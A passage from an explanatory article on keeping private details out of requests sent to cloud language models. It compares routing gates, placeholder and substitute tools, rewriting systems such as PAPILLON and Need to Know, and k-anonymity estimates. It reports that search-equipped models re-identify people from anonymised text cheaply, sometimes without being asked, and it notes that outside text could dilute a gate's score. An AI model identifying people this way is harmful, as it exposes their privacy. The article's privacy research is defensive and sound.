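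Perplexity has published a classifier, *pplx-pii-masking*, that seems to be the gate's detector or a closely related model. According to its model card, it has about 600 million parameters and marks nine kinds of private information. Eight resemble the categories in OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and the ninth covers other personal information. The model also gives the whole conversation a sensitivity score, which might catch information without its own category, such as a diagnosis. It reads at most 4,096 tokens at once, so the software must split a long contract or medical file and may miss facts that identify someone only in combination. The card gives no accuracy figures. Perplexity also offers a compressed version for Macs, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*.

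Reports differ on which local models users can run. Nuñez lists Google's Gemma E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and Perplexity's own version of Qwen3.6 35B, which the company recommends. 9to5Mac instead names a 27-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 3.8 and gives a minimum of 24 GB of memory.

When Nuñez asked about using a Chinese-made model, Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, answered that a local model does not send data to anyone. That addresses confidentiality but not the model's behavior, for which Staff pointed to a macOS feature that restricts what the agent can do on the machine.

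Administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and inspect a record of what leaves each device. The record lets a clinic find leaks that the gate missed, though only after they have happened.

Perplexity's strongest claim covers only the work given to the local model. Staff said that "none of those tokens go to the cloud". In a demonstration with a lawyer's confidential files, the company said that only anonymised legal questions were sent out. Both statements were made at a press briefing and describe how the product should work, without a measured miss rate. Perplexity also told Nuñez that it was not using the data for "post training", a later stage of model development, but it had yet to give him details about non-business accounts.

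According to Cult of Mac, every Hybrid Compute task starts in the cloud. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* mentions another Perplexity product, Portable Computer, which starts on the local machine and uses the cloud only with the user's permission. Hybrid Compute may therefore send private text to the cloud if its detector misses it, whereas a Portable Computer user has to approve the transfer first. Portable Computer is safer as long as people read what they approve.

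### What one miss can cost

In whole-request routing, a detector miss can expose the entire request, but the arithmetic is better than it first appears. A system that removes private items has to find all of them. A gate that keeps a request local whenever it finds any private item has to find only one. If it finds each item with probability r and its misses are independent, it wrongly releases a request containing n items with probability

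(1 − r)ⁿ

When any detected sensitive item sends the whole request to the trusted model, a request reaches the untrusted model by mistake only if the detector misses every sensitive item in it. At 95% recall, with independent misses, this happens to 5% of requests with one sensitive item but only 0.25% of those with two. Removing detected items instead would leave at least one behind in 9.75% of requests with two.

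This advantage disappears when the misses have a common cause. If the detector misses a whole column of bare phone numbers, the entire spreadsheet goes to the untrusted model. If the gate looks only for personal identifiers, it will miss a patient's story that contains no name or number. With several tiers, detecting one item may also not be enough. In IslandRun, a gate that detects a phone number (0.8) but misses a drug (0.9) could send the request to a private server rated 0.8, which should not receive it.

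A gate this cautious also responds to every false alarm. A single harmless date, wrongly flagged as sensitive, could keep a whole request on the weaker model and make the answer somewhat worse.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

Suppose the clinic's trusted model drafts the appeal letter, and the administrator then types "Make the second paragraph more forceful". That message contains nothing private, so if the gate scores it alone, the request goes to the provider. The chat software also attaches the earlier conversation, including the patient's file, so that the stronger model has the paragraph it needs to change.

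The gate must therefore score the whole payload, not just the latest message. The simplest safe rule gives a conversation the highest sensitivity of any turn so far. This has the same drawback as label creep, since one private message keeps every later question local, even a general one about insurance law. The user can avoid this by asking the general question in a new conversation.

IslandRun instead replaces names, places and numbers in the history with placeholders when a conversation moves to a less private destination. The route depends on the latest message, and the safety of earlier messages depends on the replacement. Langiu proposes condensing old turns into a short summary, but the claimed reduction in leakage over 15 turns is projected, not measured.

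Even a rule that takes the highest score so far can fail, because personal details that seem harmless separately can identify someone together. Lee, Park and Son study such conversations in *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*. The bus driver's age, job and town, for example, could each appear in a separate low-scoring message. To catch this, the gate has to record what the provider already knows about each person, including from requests sent days earlier.

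### Changes in wording

Two requests with the same private content can take different routes because of their wording. In PRISM, changing "I have" to "a patient has" can remove the signal that protects every other detail. Langiu's tests show a similar weakness in the cleaning model the router relies on. It removed every secret from concise, well-organised prompts, but missed 33.6% of the passwords, network addresses and similar secrets in long pasted server logs. A 30-billion-parameter model missed 54% on 50 of the hardest prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter model missed 1.2%. Testing a gate only on tidy examples would therefore overstate how well it handles real documents.

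These changes can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also exploit them. If the clinic's request includes an email from outside, the email's sender controls part of the text that the gate scores. How easily that text could lower the score depends on how the gate combines its evidence. IslandRun's patterns set a minimum score, which extra text cannot reduce. PRISM's risk score is a sum, so extra items can only raise it, although the trained function that follows may still respond in unexpected ways. Perplexity's published classifier computes its conversation score from an average over all the tokens, so a large amount of harmless text might dilute one private sentence. Perplexity also marks individual items separately, which gives some protection against this.

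Overall accuracy counts a private request sent to the provider the same as a harmless one kept local, so it doesn't measure how serious these errors are. A better test would reword each private request in several ways, add ordinary surrounding text, and count how often any version reaches a model that should not receive it.

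## Rewriting a request before the stronger model sees it

On one of its routes, PRISM alters private details at random before sending them to the cloud model. Other systems choose what to change, so that the stronger model still gets the facts it needs. This could help with the clinic's letter, which whole-request routing sends to the weaker model.

Suppose the administrator types this request, in which every detail is invented:

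> Write a letter appealing against the insurer's refusal to pay for ustekinumab. The patient is Ruth Palmer, 58, a school bus driver in Millbrook, phone 555-0142, policy number HX-20417. She has Crohn's disease, and azathioprine and infliximab have both failed.

| Method | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Redaction of everything sensitive | Write a letter appealing against the insurer's refusal to pay for [REDACTED]. The patient is [REDACTED], phone [REDACTED], policy number [REDACTED]. She has [REDACTED], and [REDACTED] have both failed. |
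| Placeholders for identifiers | Write a letter appealing against the insurer's refusal to pay for ustekinumab. The patient is [PERSON_1], 58, a school bus driver in [PLACE_1], phone [PHONE_1], policy number [POLICY_1]. She has Crohn's disease, and azathioprine and infliximab have both failed. |
| Task-aware rewriting | Write a letter from a clinic appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for ustekinumab for an adult with Crohn's disease. Azathioprine and infliximab have both failed. Leave spaces for the patient's name and policy number. |

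Redaction makes the request safe but also removes the medical argument, so nobody could answer it well. The placeholder version keeps the argument but also sends the patient's age and job, which the rewritten version omits. The leakage score doesn't reflect this difference, because the placeholder and rewritten versions both score 40% on the same five private items as before.

The job may be relevant. Crohn's disease can cause a sudden need for a toilet, and a school bus driver cannot easily stop, so a good letter might mention this. The stronger model can't make this argument from the rewritten request, so the trusted model has to add it afterwards.

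### Placeholders and restoration

Placeholder software keeps a table on the user's machine that links each placeholder to the real value, such as [PERSON_1] to Ruth Palmer. When the answer arrives, the software replaces the placeholders with the real values. The software can only protect what its detector finds.

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested existing open tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in British English. The best tool for each language left at least one whole private value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. The documents averaged 26 to 30 such values each, some in awkward formats, such as numbers written out in words. Beskorovainyi's own engine, which builds on two of the tools, reduced both figures to 0.3% or less. That result probably overstates how well the engine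 works, because the test documents came from the same generator used to develop it.

The study also tested how well the engine put the private values back after two small models wrote summaries and reply letters from the cleaned documents. Across 760 English answers, the engine restored all but one placeholder correctly. In Russian, it restored 94.6% of name placeholders correctly with the worse of the two models. Russian names change their endings with their role in the sentence, and the software often chose the wrong form. Larger hosted models may handle placeholders differently. The test also did not check that each value returned to the right place, which matters in a letter that names both a patient and a doctor.

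Models sometimes invent placeholders too. Beskorovainyi counted 21 in the English answers and 85 in the Russian ones, many of them for an organisation the document never named. The local table has no entry for an invented placeholder, so the clinic's finished letter could contain a stray "[ORG_2]".

Systems differ in how strictly they match placeholders when restoring the original details. *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the local table and the entry passes further checks, so a placeholder that the model has reworded stays unresolved. Beskorovainyi's engine accepts changes such as a missing bracket, and it restored all 65 placeholders that the models had altered in English. The strict rule leaves more placeholders unresolved but is less likely to insert the wrong private detail. Neither approach helps when the answer paraphrases the hidden content,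 a weakness that *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) points out in methods that rely on a local table.

### Realistic substitutes

Some tools send a made-up value instead of a visible placeholder, so Ruth Palmer might become Laura Bennett. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that does this on the user's machine and restores the real values in the answer. It also keeps two copies of each conversation. The user sees the real values and the provider receives only the substitutes, so a follow-up question does not resend the original details.

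Jathanna compared the two approaches with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Substitutes scored 94.85% and placeholders 81.59%. This is weak evidence about usefulness, because a request about the wrong disease can look very similar to the original. Some details can't be replaced freely. A restaurant search with a made-up city would be useless, so for such searches SurrogateShield changes only the house number, by 2 to 8, and the provider still learns roughly where the user is.

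*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) tested when a false value is worse than a missing one. The researchers took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed or replaced one statement at a time, and had a separate model score the answers. When the user wanted a specific task done, removing health information scored 14 points higher on that model's scale than replacing it, which the researchers attribute to the invented condition acting as a false premise. In conversations where the user wanted support, replacement scored 1.6 points higher, because the model could still respond with sympathy. Only about 3% of the sensitive statements in the full dataset concern health, so the 14-point figure may depend on a handful of prompts. The direction still makes sense, because a false diagnosis would ruin the clinic's letter in a way that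 a false name would not.

### How PAPILLON works

PAPILLON, the system that Siyan and colleagues built for privacy-conscious delegation, doesn't need a table of substitutions. It works in three steps:

1. The trusted model reads the user's query q and writes a cleaned prompt q′.
2. The untrusted model answers q′ without seeing q.
3. The trusted model reads that answer alongside q and writes the final response.

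In the clinic's case, the trusted model could write the third version in the table, then add the patient's name, policy number and perhaps the argument about the bus to the draft letter it receives. This flexibility depends on the trusted model's judgement about what to leave out of the request and what to add to the draft.

The system scores quality by asking a judging model whether one response is at least as good as another. Let s₁ be 1 if the judge says that PAPILLON's response is at least as good as a target response, and 0 if not. Let s₂ be the judge's answer when the two responses swap places. Then

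Quality = s₁ if s₁ ≠ s₂, and 1 if s₁ = s₂

PAPILLON therefore fails on quality only if the judge prefers the target both times. If the judge's two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie, which counts as a success. A judge that chose at random would pass 75% of responses, so noise in the judge pulls every score towards 75%. When people compared 50 pairs of responses, the majority agreed with the score on 34. Leakage is, as before, the share of the query's private items that q′ contains.

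An automatic optimiser then searched for better instructions for the trusted model. It rewarded high quality, low leakage and prompts that a model could use.

The dataset, PUPA, contains 901 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Siyan and colleagues chose queries involving job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails and messages, where private details tend to be explicit. GPT-4o-mini redacted each query, and the items it removed, about three per query, became the list of private items. The researchers used 664 queries for optimisation and kept the other 237 for testing. They acknowledge that medical conditions are harder to extract than names and companies, so results on PUPA provide little evidence about cases like the clinic's.

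### Results with 2024 models

The main experiment, from 2024, used Llama 3.1 8B as the trusted model and GPT-4o-mini as the untrusted one. The target responses were the original answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4, so even GPT-4o-mini scored below 100% when given the full query.

| System | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full query | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |
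| GPT-4o-mini with a redacted query | 77.2% | 0% |

Users got worse answers when they sent redacted queries to the stronger model than when they kept everything on the weaker model, which had all the facts. Outperforming redaction is therefore weak evidence that a rewriting method is useful.

PAPILLON beat the local-only baseline by 4 percentage points, or nine or ten more acceptable answers across 237 queries. However, it also revealed 7.5% of the private items to the provider.

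The choice of trusted model mattered much more than the choice of untrusted model. With Llama 3.2 1B as the trusted model, the optimised pipeline reached only 58.0% quality and leaked 39.3%. Mistral Small almost matched the best quality, at 85.3%, but leaked 27.4%. Among untrusted models, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.3% on full queries and GPT-4-turbo scored 91.0%, but replacing the first with the second inside PAPILLON only raised the final quality from 83.8% to 87.4%. This suggests that much of the final quality came from the trusted model.

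In an example from Liu and colleagues, the owner of a company that lends people money for pizza and clothes asks what to do about rising losses from unpaid loans. Their system tells the remote model about the problem but not what the loans are for, and the remote model gives general advice about bad loans. A local model with 4 billion parameters then adds recommendations specific to the business, such as capping loan amounts and asking for part of the price upfront. The user may believe these recommendations came from the stronger model.

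PAPILLON also sometimes removed the task itself. Asked to paraphrase a text message about a customer's clothes, it sent "Paraphrase the message about a customer's attire and a suit for sale", without the message. In another case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but PAPILLON sent a question about cheap transport.

### Later tests on the same queries

Two studies from 2026 report very different results for PAPILLON's approach. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) used PUPA to compare prompt-optimisation methods. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on many personal computers, was given instructions from the paper's own optimiser and averaged 95.8% on quality and 96.1% on the privacy of its outgoing requests over five runs. Better small models and better instructions have clearly helped. But a model this capable might answer many of the queries well by itself,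 so the result doesn't show how much the remote model contributed.

Liu and colleagues retested the optimised PAPILLON on the 237 test queries with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Leakage was 2.75%, but the judge rated only 25% of responses as comparable to or better than the answer to the original prompt. For their own system, the judge gave that rating to 58% of responses in its more private mode, with 15% leakage, and 77% in its less private mode, with 49% leakage.

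The drop from 85.5% to 25% probably has more to do with how quality was measured than with PAPILLON itself. Siyan and colleagues compared responses with old answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and counted every inconsistent verdict as a success. A stricter judge, or target answers from a stronger model, would lower the score even if PAPILLON's responses stayed the same. A quality score means little without the score the local model gets on its own, using the same judge and target answers.

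### Learning when to delegate

Where PAPILLON rewrites the query, *Privacy-R1* splits it into sentences and uses a small trained network to send each one to the local or the remote model. The local model then combines the answers. The network considers all the sentences together, which matters when "she" in one sentence refers to a name in another. A version that judged each sentence separately scored 13 points lower on quality.

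The network first learns a cautious rule, which keeps every sentence with a private item local. It then learns by reinforcement, trying different choices and repeating those that earn a higher reward:

R = TaskGain − λ × Leakage²

TaskGain is 1 if the judge finds the final response at least as good as the target, and 0 otherwise. The setting λ, normally 5, controls how heavily leaks are penalized. If the clinic's request has five private items, disclosing two of them, the diagnosis and the failed drugs, gives a penalty of 5 × 0.4² = 0.8, which is less than the TaskGain of 1 for a good letter. Disclosing a third item raises the penalty to 1.8, which is more than the maximum TaskGain.

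Squaring the leakage discourages severe leaks. With an unsquared penalty, 16.2% of test queries leaked more than four-fifths of their private items, compared with 1.1% with a squared penalty. Developers can also make the router more cautious by raising λ. In a test on medical dialogues, raising it from 1 to 20 cut leakage from 15.5% to 1.2% but also lowered quality from 90.1% to 79.2%.

The reward doesn't distinguish a phone number from a diagnosis, except through their effect on the answer. Routing whole sentences also works only if private and necessary facts are in different sentences. In the clinic's request, the sentence about Crohn's disease can be sent while the one with the name stays local. If the administrator had written "Ruth Palmer has Crohn's disease", the name and the diagnosis would have to be sent together or kept local together.

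With Llama 3.1 8B on PUPA, the router scored 86.1% on quality and leaked 4.5%, slightly better than PAPILLON on both. The quality difference is one or two of the 237 queries. Dumitrescu and colleagues warn that on small benchmarks a single run can give a misleading ranking, and a gap this small could easily be chance.

A more serious problem is that *Privacy-R1* appears to have taken its local-only baseline from the wrong column of Siyan and colleagues' results. It gives the baseline as 71.8%, which is the score they reported for the PAPILLON pipeline before optimisation. Its baselines for the three other local models that both papers tested also match the pipeline scores. Against the 81.5% that Llama 3.1 8B scored alone, the router's gain is 4.6 points, not the more than 14 points implied by the 71.8% baseline.

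The router did better on the medical dialogues, to which GPT-5 had added invented names, dates and record numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had 89.5% quality and 5.1% leakage, compared with 82.0% and 9.2% for PAPILLON.

### Training a rewriter on what the task needs

*Need to Know*, from June 2026, returns to rewriting but gives the rewriter a clearer training signal. Each training query comes with a list of essential spans, which are the pieces of text the remote model needs, and a list of sensitive spans that it doesn't need. The paper uses these lists to put contextual integrity into practice.

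The rewriter, a model with 3 billion parameters, produces several versions of each query and learns from their scores. A version that includes any unneeded sensitive item scores −1, whatever its other merits. Otherwise,

R = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − y/ℓ))

Here ρ is the share of essential spans that the version keeps, α is a setting between 0 and 1, y is the version's length and ℓ is a target length. The reward rises with ρ, but the first few spans count most. If α were 0.5, keeping a quarter of the essential spans would give half the maximum reward. The last factor discourages padding, and a version twice the target length loses 63% of its reward.

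For the clinic's letter, this rule would never allow the phone number to be revealed for the sake of a better answer, while the reward in *Privacy-R1* might. When the researchers removed the penalty for leaks, unneeded details appeared in 49.7% of rewrites of general queries, up from 8.0%. When they removed the reward for keeping essential spans, the rewriter learned to send almost nothing, and the share of essential spans it kept in medical queries fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

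### DelegateCI-Bench

The same paper introduced DelegateCI-Bench, a benchmark of 3,167 samples with both lists attached. Of these, 2,217 are general queries and 950 are medical.

For most of the general queries, software chose a task and a set of personal facts, and decided which facts the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a natural request containing all the facts. GPT-4o read the request without seeing the lists and sorted the facts itself, and the researchers discarded any sample where its sorting differed from the software's. Another 345 general queries came from real WildChat users. The medical samples are exam questions with known answers, to which GPT-4o added irrelevant personal details.

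This way of building synthetic queries suits people who mention private matters while asking for something else. It fits people who paste in a file less well. For example, the software that built the queries treats no personal fact as essential to translation or summarisation, but nobody can translate a patient's letter without its contents.

The researchers tested the methods on 1,600 held-out samples, with GPT-4o as the remote model. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model. PUFT is an earlier method in which the local model sorts details into needed and unneeded before it rewrites the request. A leak means that at least one unneeded sensitive item stayed in the rewritten request. General quality is the share of responses that a judge found at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full query, and medical quality is the share of correct answers.

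| Method | General: queries with a leak | General: quality | Medical: queries with a leak | Medical: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full query | All exposed | 100% | All exposed | 79.5% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | None | 87.2% | None | 60.7% |

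Presidio, the pattern-based tool, let an unneeded detail through in 89.6% of general queries. It looks for details such as names and dates, but people overshare about their health, money and families. On the medical queries it leaked less than any other method, probably because the added details were mostly of types it recognises. It also came within 2.5 points of the trained rewriter's accuracy. When the private details are ordinary identifiers, a simple tool may do almost as well as a trained one.

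On PAPILLON's medical questions, the user would have been better off without the stronger model, in both accuracy and privacy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.7% of the questions correctly alone but only 49.2% after consulting GPT-4o through PAPILLON, and 46.7% of the prompts sent to GPT-4o leaked unneeded information.

Part of the explanation is that PAPILLON removed too much, keeping only 61.7% of the facts that decided the answer. GPT-4o may then have confidently answered a different question, and the local model may have relied on that answer. Missing facts can't explain everything, because PUFT kept even fewer of them and still beat the baseline. The local model's skill also matters. With Qwen 2.5 7B, PAPILLON kept 80.6% of the essential facts and raised accuracy from 47.3% to 59.0%.

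PAPILLON's 3.0% leak rate on general queries is doubtful because the same results show 4.6% of individual unneeded items leaking. Both figures can be right only if the few leaking queries held far more items than the rest.

The trained rewriter had the best quality of the protected methods in the table and low leak rates on both kinds of query. It still closed only about a third of the gap between the local model and GPT-4o on medical questions.

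### Why one test finds 8% and another 68%

*Need to Know* also used GPT-4o-mini to check the rewrites for privacy problems. The model found at least one in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts, although the paper's headline leak rates are 8.0% and 4.2%.

The headline test checks whether all the main words of each item on the list of unneeded details appear in the rewrite, or whether the rewrite is close to the item in meaning. It ignores items that overlap with an essential span and facts that nobody listed. The judge, by contrast, could flag any sensitive detail. It also looked for combinations of ordinary facts that might identify someone, and found them in 39.6% of the rewrites.

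Training used essentially the same test as the main measurement, so the rewriter could learn what that test detects, whereas PAPILLON and PUFT could not. The differences between the methods were much smaller under the judge, which is a more independent measure.

| Method | At least one problem | Sensitive detail copied directly |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| PAPILLON | 76.4% | 15.8% |
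| PUFT | 70.4% | 21.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 68.4% | 23.0% |

The paper states that its trained rewriter has the lowest combined rate of direct copies and close paraphrases, but its results show a lower rate for PAPILLON (20.0%) than for the trained rewriter (25.2%).

The 68.4% figure is not a true leak rate either, because the judge could count details that the task required. Under its instructions, the list of unneeded details was only a hint. The judge might flag "an adult with Crohn's disease" in the clinic's rewritten request, although the letter would be pointless without the diagnosis. The headline rate is more informative for a user who wants to hide a particular list of details, and the judge's figure for one who wants the provider to learn nothing sensitive.

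### Details that the rewriter makes up

Rewriting can also add sensitive details that the original query neither stated nor implied. The judge found such details in 7.2% of all rewrites, with rates of 6.6% for the trained rewriter and 9.2% for PAPILLON. In one medical question, a child suddenly turned pale and stopped running. In the rewrite, the child was "playing with a pet Chihuahua".

A made-up dog probably does little harm, but a made-up symptom or failed drug could change the stronger model's advice. The invented fact might remain in the clinic's final letter if the trusted model doesn't notice that the draft contradicts the patient's file. An insurer that found a false treatment history could reject the appeal and start to doubt the clinic.

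Leakage scores cannot catch this error, because they only measure whether facts from the original query appear in the outgoing prompt. Catching it would require a separate check that traces every fact in the prompt back to the query. *Need to Know* recommends explicit constraints against invented details but leaves them to future work. Until rewriters have such constraints, the administrator should compare the treatment history in the finished letter with the patient's file before sending it.

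## What can still be inferred from a cleaned request

A rewritten request can still reveal too much to the provider, even if the rewrite removes every identifier and invents nothing. The remaining facts may fit only one person, and a capable model may be able to identify that person. Sometimes the user wants to hide the task itself.

### Counting the people who fit

The standard measure of how well a person blends into a crowd is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers, so that anyone who knows those facts about a person still has at least k records to choose from. A chatbot request has no dataset around it, so Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, count matching people in the population instead:

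k = n × p

Here n is the size of the population and p is the share of it that has every trait in the text.

Take the clinic's patient, with round figures invented for illustration. Suppose that 1 person in 80 is 58, 1 in 1,000 drives a school bus and 1 in 250 has Crohn's disease. If these traits are unrelated, then in a country of 340 million people

k = 340,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/1,000 × 1/250 = 17

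The placeholder version of the clinic's request, which hides the town, is in roughly that position. If the request also names a town of 10,000 people, the same multiplication gives 0.0005, so the patient is almost certainly the only match. Removing the job but keeping the town gives 0.5, which still probably means one person. Rewriters often leave such combinations in, as the judge in *Need to Know* found.

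*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a person as re-identified if fewer than five people fit the description, a threshold that follows guidance on releasing health data. It also cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth single out 87% of Americans.

Multiplying shares gives the right answer only if the traits are independent. School bus drivers are probably older than average, and if 1 driver in 30 is 58, the clinic's k rises from 17 to about 45. People with Crohn's disease may also avoid a job with few toilet breaks. If the disease is half as common among drivers, k falls to about 23.

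Multiplying the shares of people who have each attribute can make someone look rarer or more common than they are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of social anxiety, which affects about 10% of people in general but 50% of autistic people, so multiplying makes an autistic person with social anxiety look five times rarer than they are. Krčo and colleagues mention a chief executive who is a 30-year-old woman. Few chief executives are young women, so multiplying would make her look more common, and therefore harder to identify, than she is.

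To handle dependence, Zheng and colleagues built a method called BRANCH. A language model picks out the personal facts in a text, orders them and decides which earlier facts each one depends on. It then estimates each share separately, such as the percentage of a town's technology workers who are mothers, and a program multiplies the results. On test documents with carefully researched answers, the best version's estimates were within a factor of five of those answers 73% of the time. The same model was that close 59% of the time when it reasoned step by step without this structure.

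A k of 1 means that someone who already knew all of those facts about an acquaintance could recognise that acquaintance, not that anyone on the internet could name them.

### Adding k-anonymity to delegation

In August 2026, Siyan and colleagues added a simplified version of BRANCH to PAPILLON, using PUPA-SD, a set of 166 queries they had collected for *Beyond Direct Identifiers*. They took the queries from the first 20,000 conversations in each of two public collections. In one query, a user asks for a business name for a 13-year-old girl who makes K-pop dance videos. These details narrow down who she is, even without a name or identifying number.

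As before, an optimiser searched for better instructions for the trusted model. This time it also rewarded a higher k in the outgoing prompt, scored as

log k ÷ log 400,000,000

where 400 million is a rough figure for the number of English speakers. A k of 1 scores 0, a k of 17 scores 0.14 and a k of 100,000 scores 0.58. The logarithm keeps these differences visible, whereas dividing k by 400 million would put all three close to zero.

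The researchers then tested the new instructions on the held-out queries from PUPA, their older dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the untrusted model. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after optimisation.

| Trusted model | Quality | Leakage of identifiers | k-anonymity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 → 48.1 | 44.5 → 33.3 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 95.5 |
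| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 → 82.8 | 24.9 → 35.8 | 96.0 → 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 26.9 → 45.6 | 55.0 → 62.1 | 93.9 → 94.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.5 → 64.8 | 54.4 → 63.0 | 95.5 → 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4 → 79.7 | 35.1 → 66.5 | 93.7 → 89.4 |

Leakage fell for two of the six trusted models and rose for the other four. The optimiser's score left out the leakage of identifiers, so it did not penalise these increases. The k-anonymity term could not make up for the omission, because the estimator is instructed to skip unique identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. A prompt with Ruth Palmer's phone number in it can therefore score as well as one without.

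The k-anonymity scores also had little room to improve. When the estimator finds too little information, it treats all 400 million people as possible matches, which gives a perfect score. Siyan and colleagues suspect this explains why the scores barely moved, but they did not count how often it happened.

They also warn that the shares come from a language model's memory and that they have not calibrated the estimates against real population statistics. Queries with more identifiers did tend to get a lower k, with a correlation of −0.40, but they point out that this was bound to happen because the estimate depends on how many facts the software detects.

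Such an estimate can flag a prompt that combines a town, a job and an illness, but it is too rough for a rule such as "send if k is at least 5". Even the full BRANCH method was wrong by more than a factor of five in over a quarter of cases, so the true value could easily be 3 when the estimate is 20.

### Naming people from anonymised text

A low k does harm only if someone can find the matching person. Finding that person once took a skilled investigator hours, but several experiments in 2026 used language models with web search instead.

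Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after redacting some details. In 24 of them, scientists discussed work they had published. A model with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications, relying on details such as methods, timelines and who was on the team. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

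Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and passed the summary to a search agent. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who do.

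*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), published in October, presents a test that also measures defences. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from the web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interview was based on. The five best model set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people, taking between 41 and 258 seconds on average. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% without web search, using only their training.

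Wen and Li then protected 143 of the interviews in different ways. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the starting rates are high.

| Protection | Average success of 12 set-ups | Success of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar items masked with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.7% |
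| Identifying passages found by a trained model and redacted | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking did little because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a time period. False details worked better, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Realistic substitutes therefore protect less than they seem to if the rest of the story stays true. Instructing the models not to identify anyone cut their average success at identification to 21.6%, but a provider that wanted to identify someone would write its own instructions.

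Writing style and subject matter can be enough to identify the author of a request, even without biographical details. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, a 2026 study of anonymised papers, models picked the right author from a few candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. A trusted model that rewrites the request in its own words probably removes some of these clues.

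Plainly stated facts are also easier to remove than facts the text only implies. Krčo and colleagues ran 12 anonymisation tools on synthetic texts that matched US census records, then had a language model recover what it could. On average, the model re-identified 44% of people whose details appeared in a standard form and 69% of those whose details appeared in an unusual one. When the text only implied the details, most tools barely reduced the risk of re-identification.

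A model may even identify someone when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with a single person in common. When the request was for ordinary analysis, such as whether people who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 linked the person across the tables in 77% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 13%. But the user had supplied both tables, which makes linking much easier than it would be from one cleaned request.

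Most of these experiments used long texts by people with public careers, so the rates shouldn't be read as the risk to an average chatbot user. A web search would probably not find Ruth Palmer, because little on the public web would connect a school bus driver with Crohn's disease. A provider with access to pharmacy or insurance records would have a much better chance of identifying her. The people most at risk from search alone are those whose work is easy to look up, such as scientists, writers and company founders.

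### When the task is the secret

Sometimes the user cares more about hiding the situation behind a request than the names in it. *Ask Without Telling* gives the example of a public health authority that has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals after a sudden rise in infections. Its trusted model can replace the hospitals' names, stocks and demands with placeholders, but the request still shows that a health authority is short of supplies, and an observer could guess that an emergency is under way.

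The paper divides this kind of secret into the context (here, hospitals in a shortage) and the operation (allocating limited stock). One way to hide both is to send the real request along with decoys, which are plausible requests about other things. However, the provider can still read the real request, and every decoy costs money.

PriCon, the paper's own system, sends a different problem with the same solution. For one type of supply, the authority wants to choose an amount x for each hospital h so as to minimise

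Σ wₕ × ℓ(dₕ − xₕ), where Σ xₕ ≤ B

Here dₕ is the hospital's demand, wₕ its priority, B the available stock and ℓ a function that measures the harm from a shortage. Nothing in the formula is specific to medicine. The trusted model first reduces the task to this form, replacing hospitals with "demand groups" and supplies with "resource types". It then writes a new story around the formula, in which a data centre must divide its graphics processors (GPUs) among AI training jobs.

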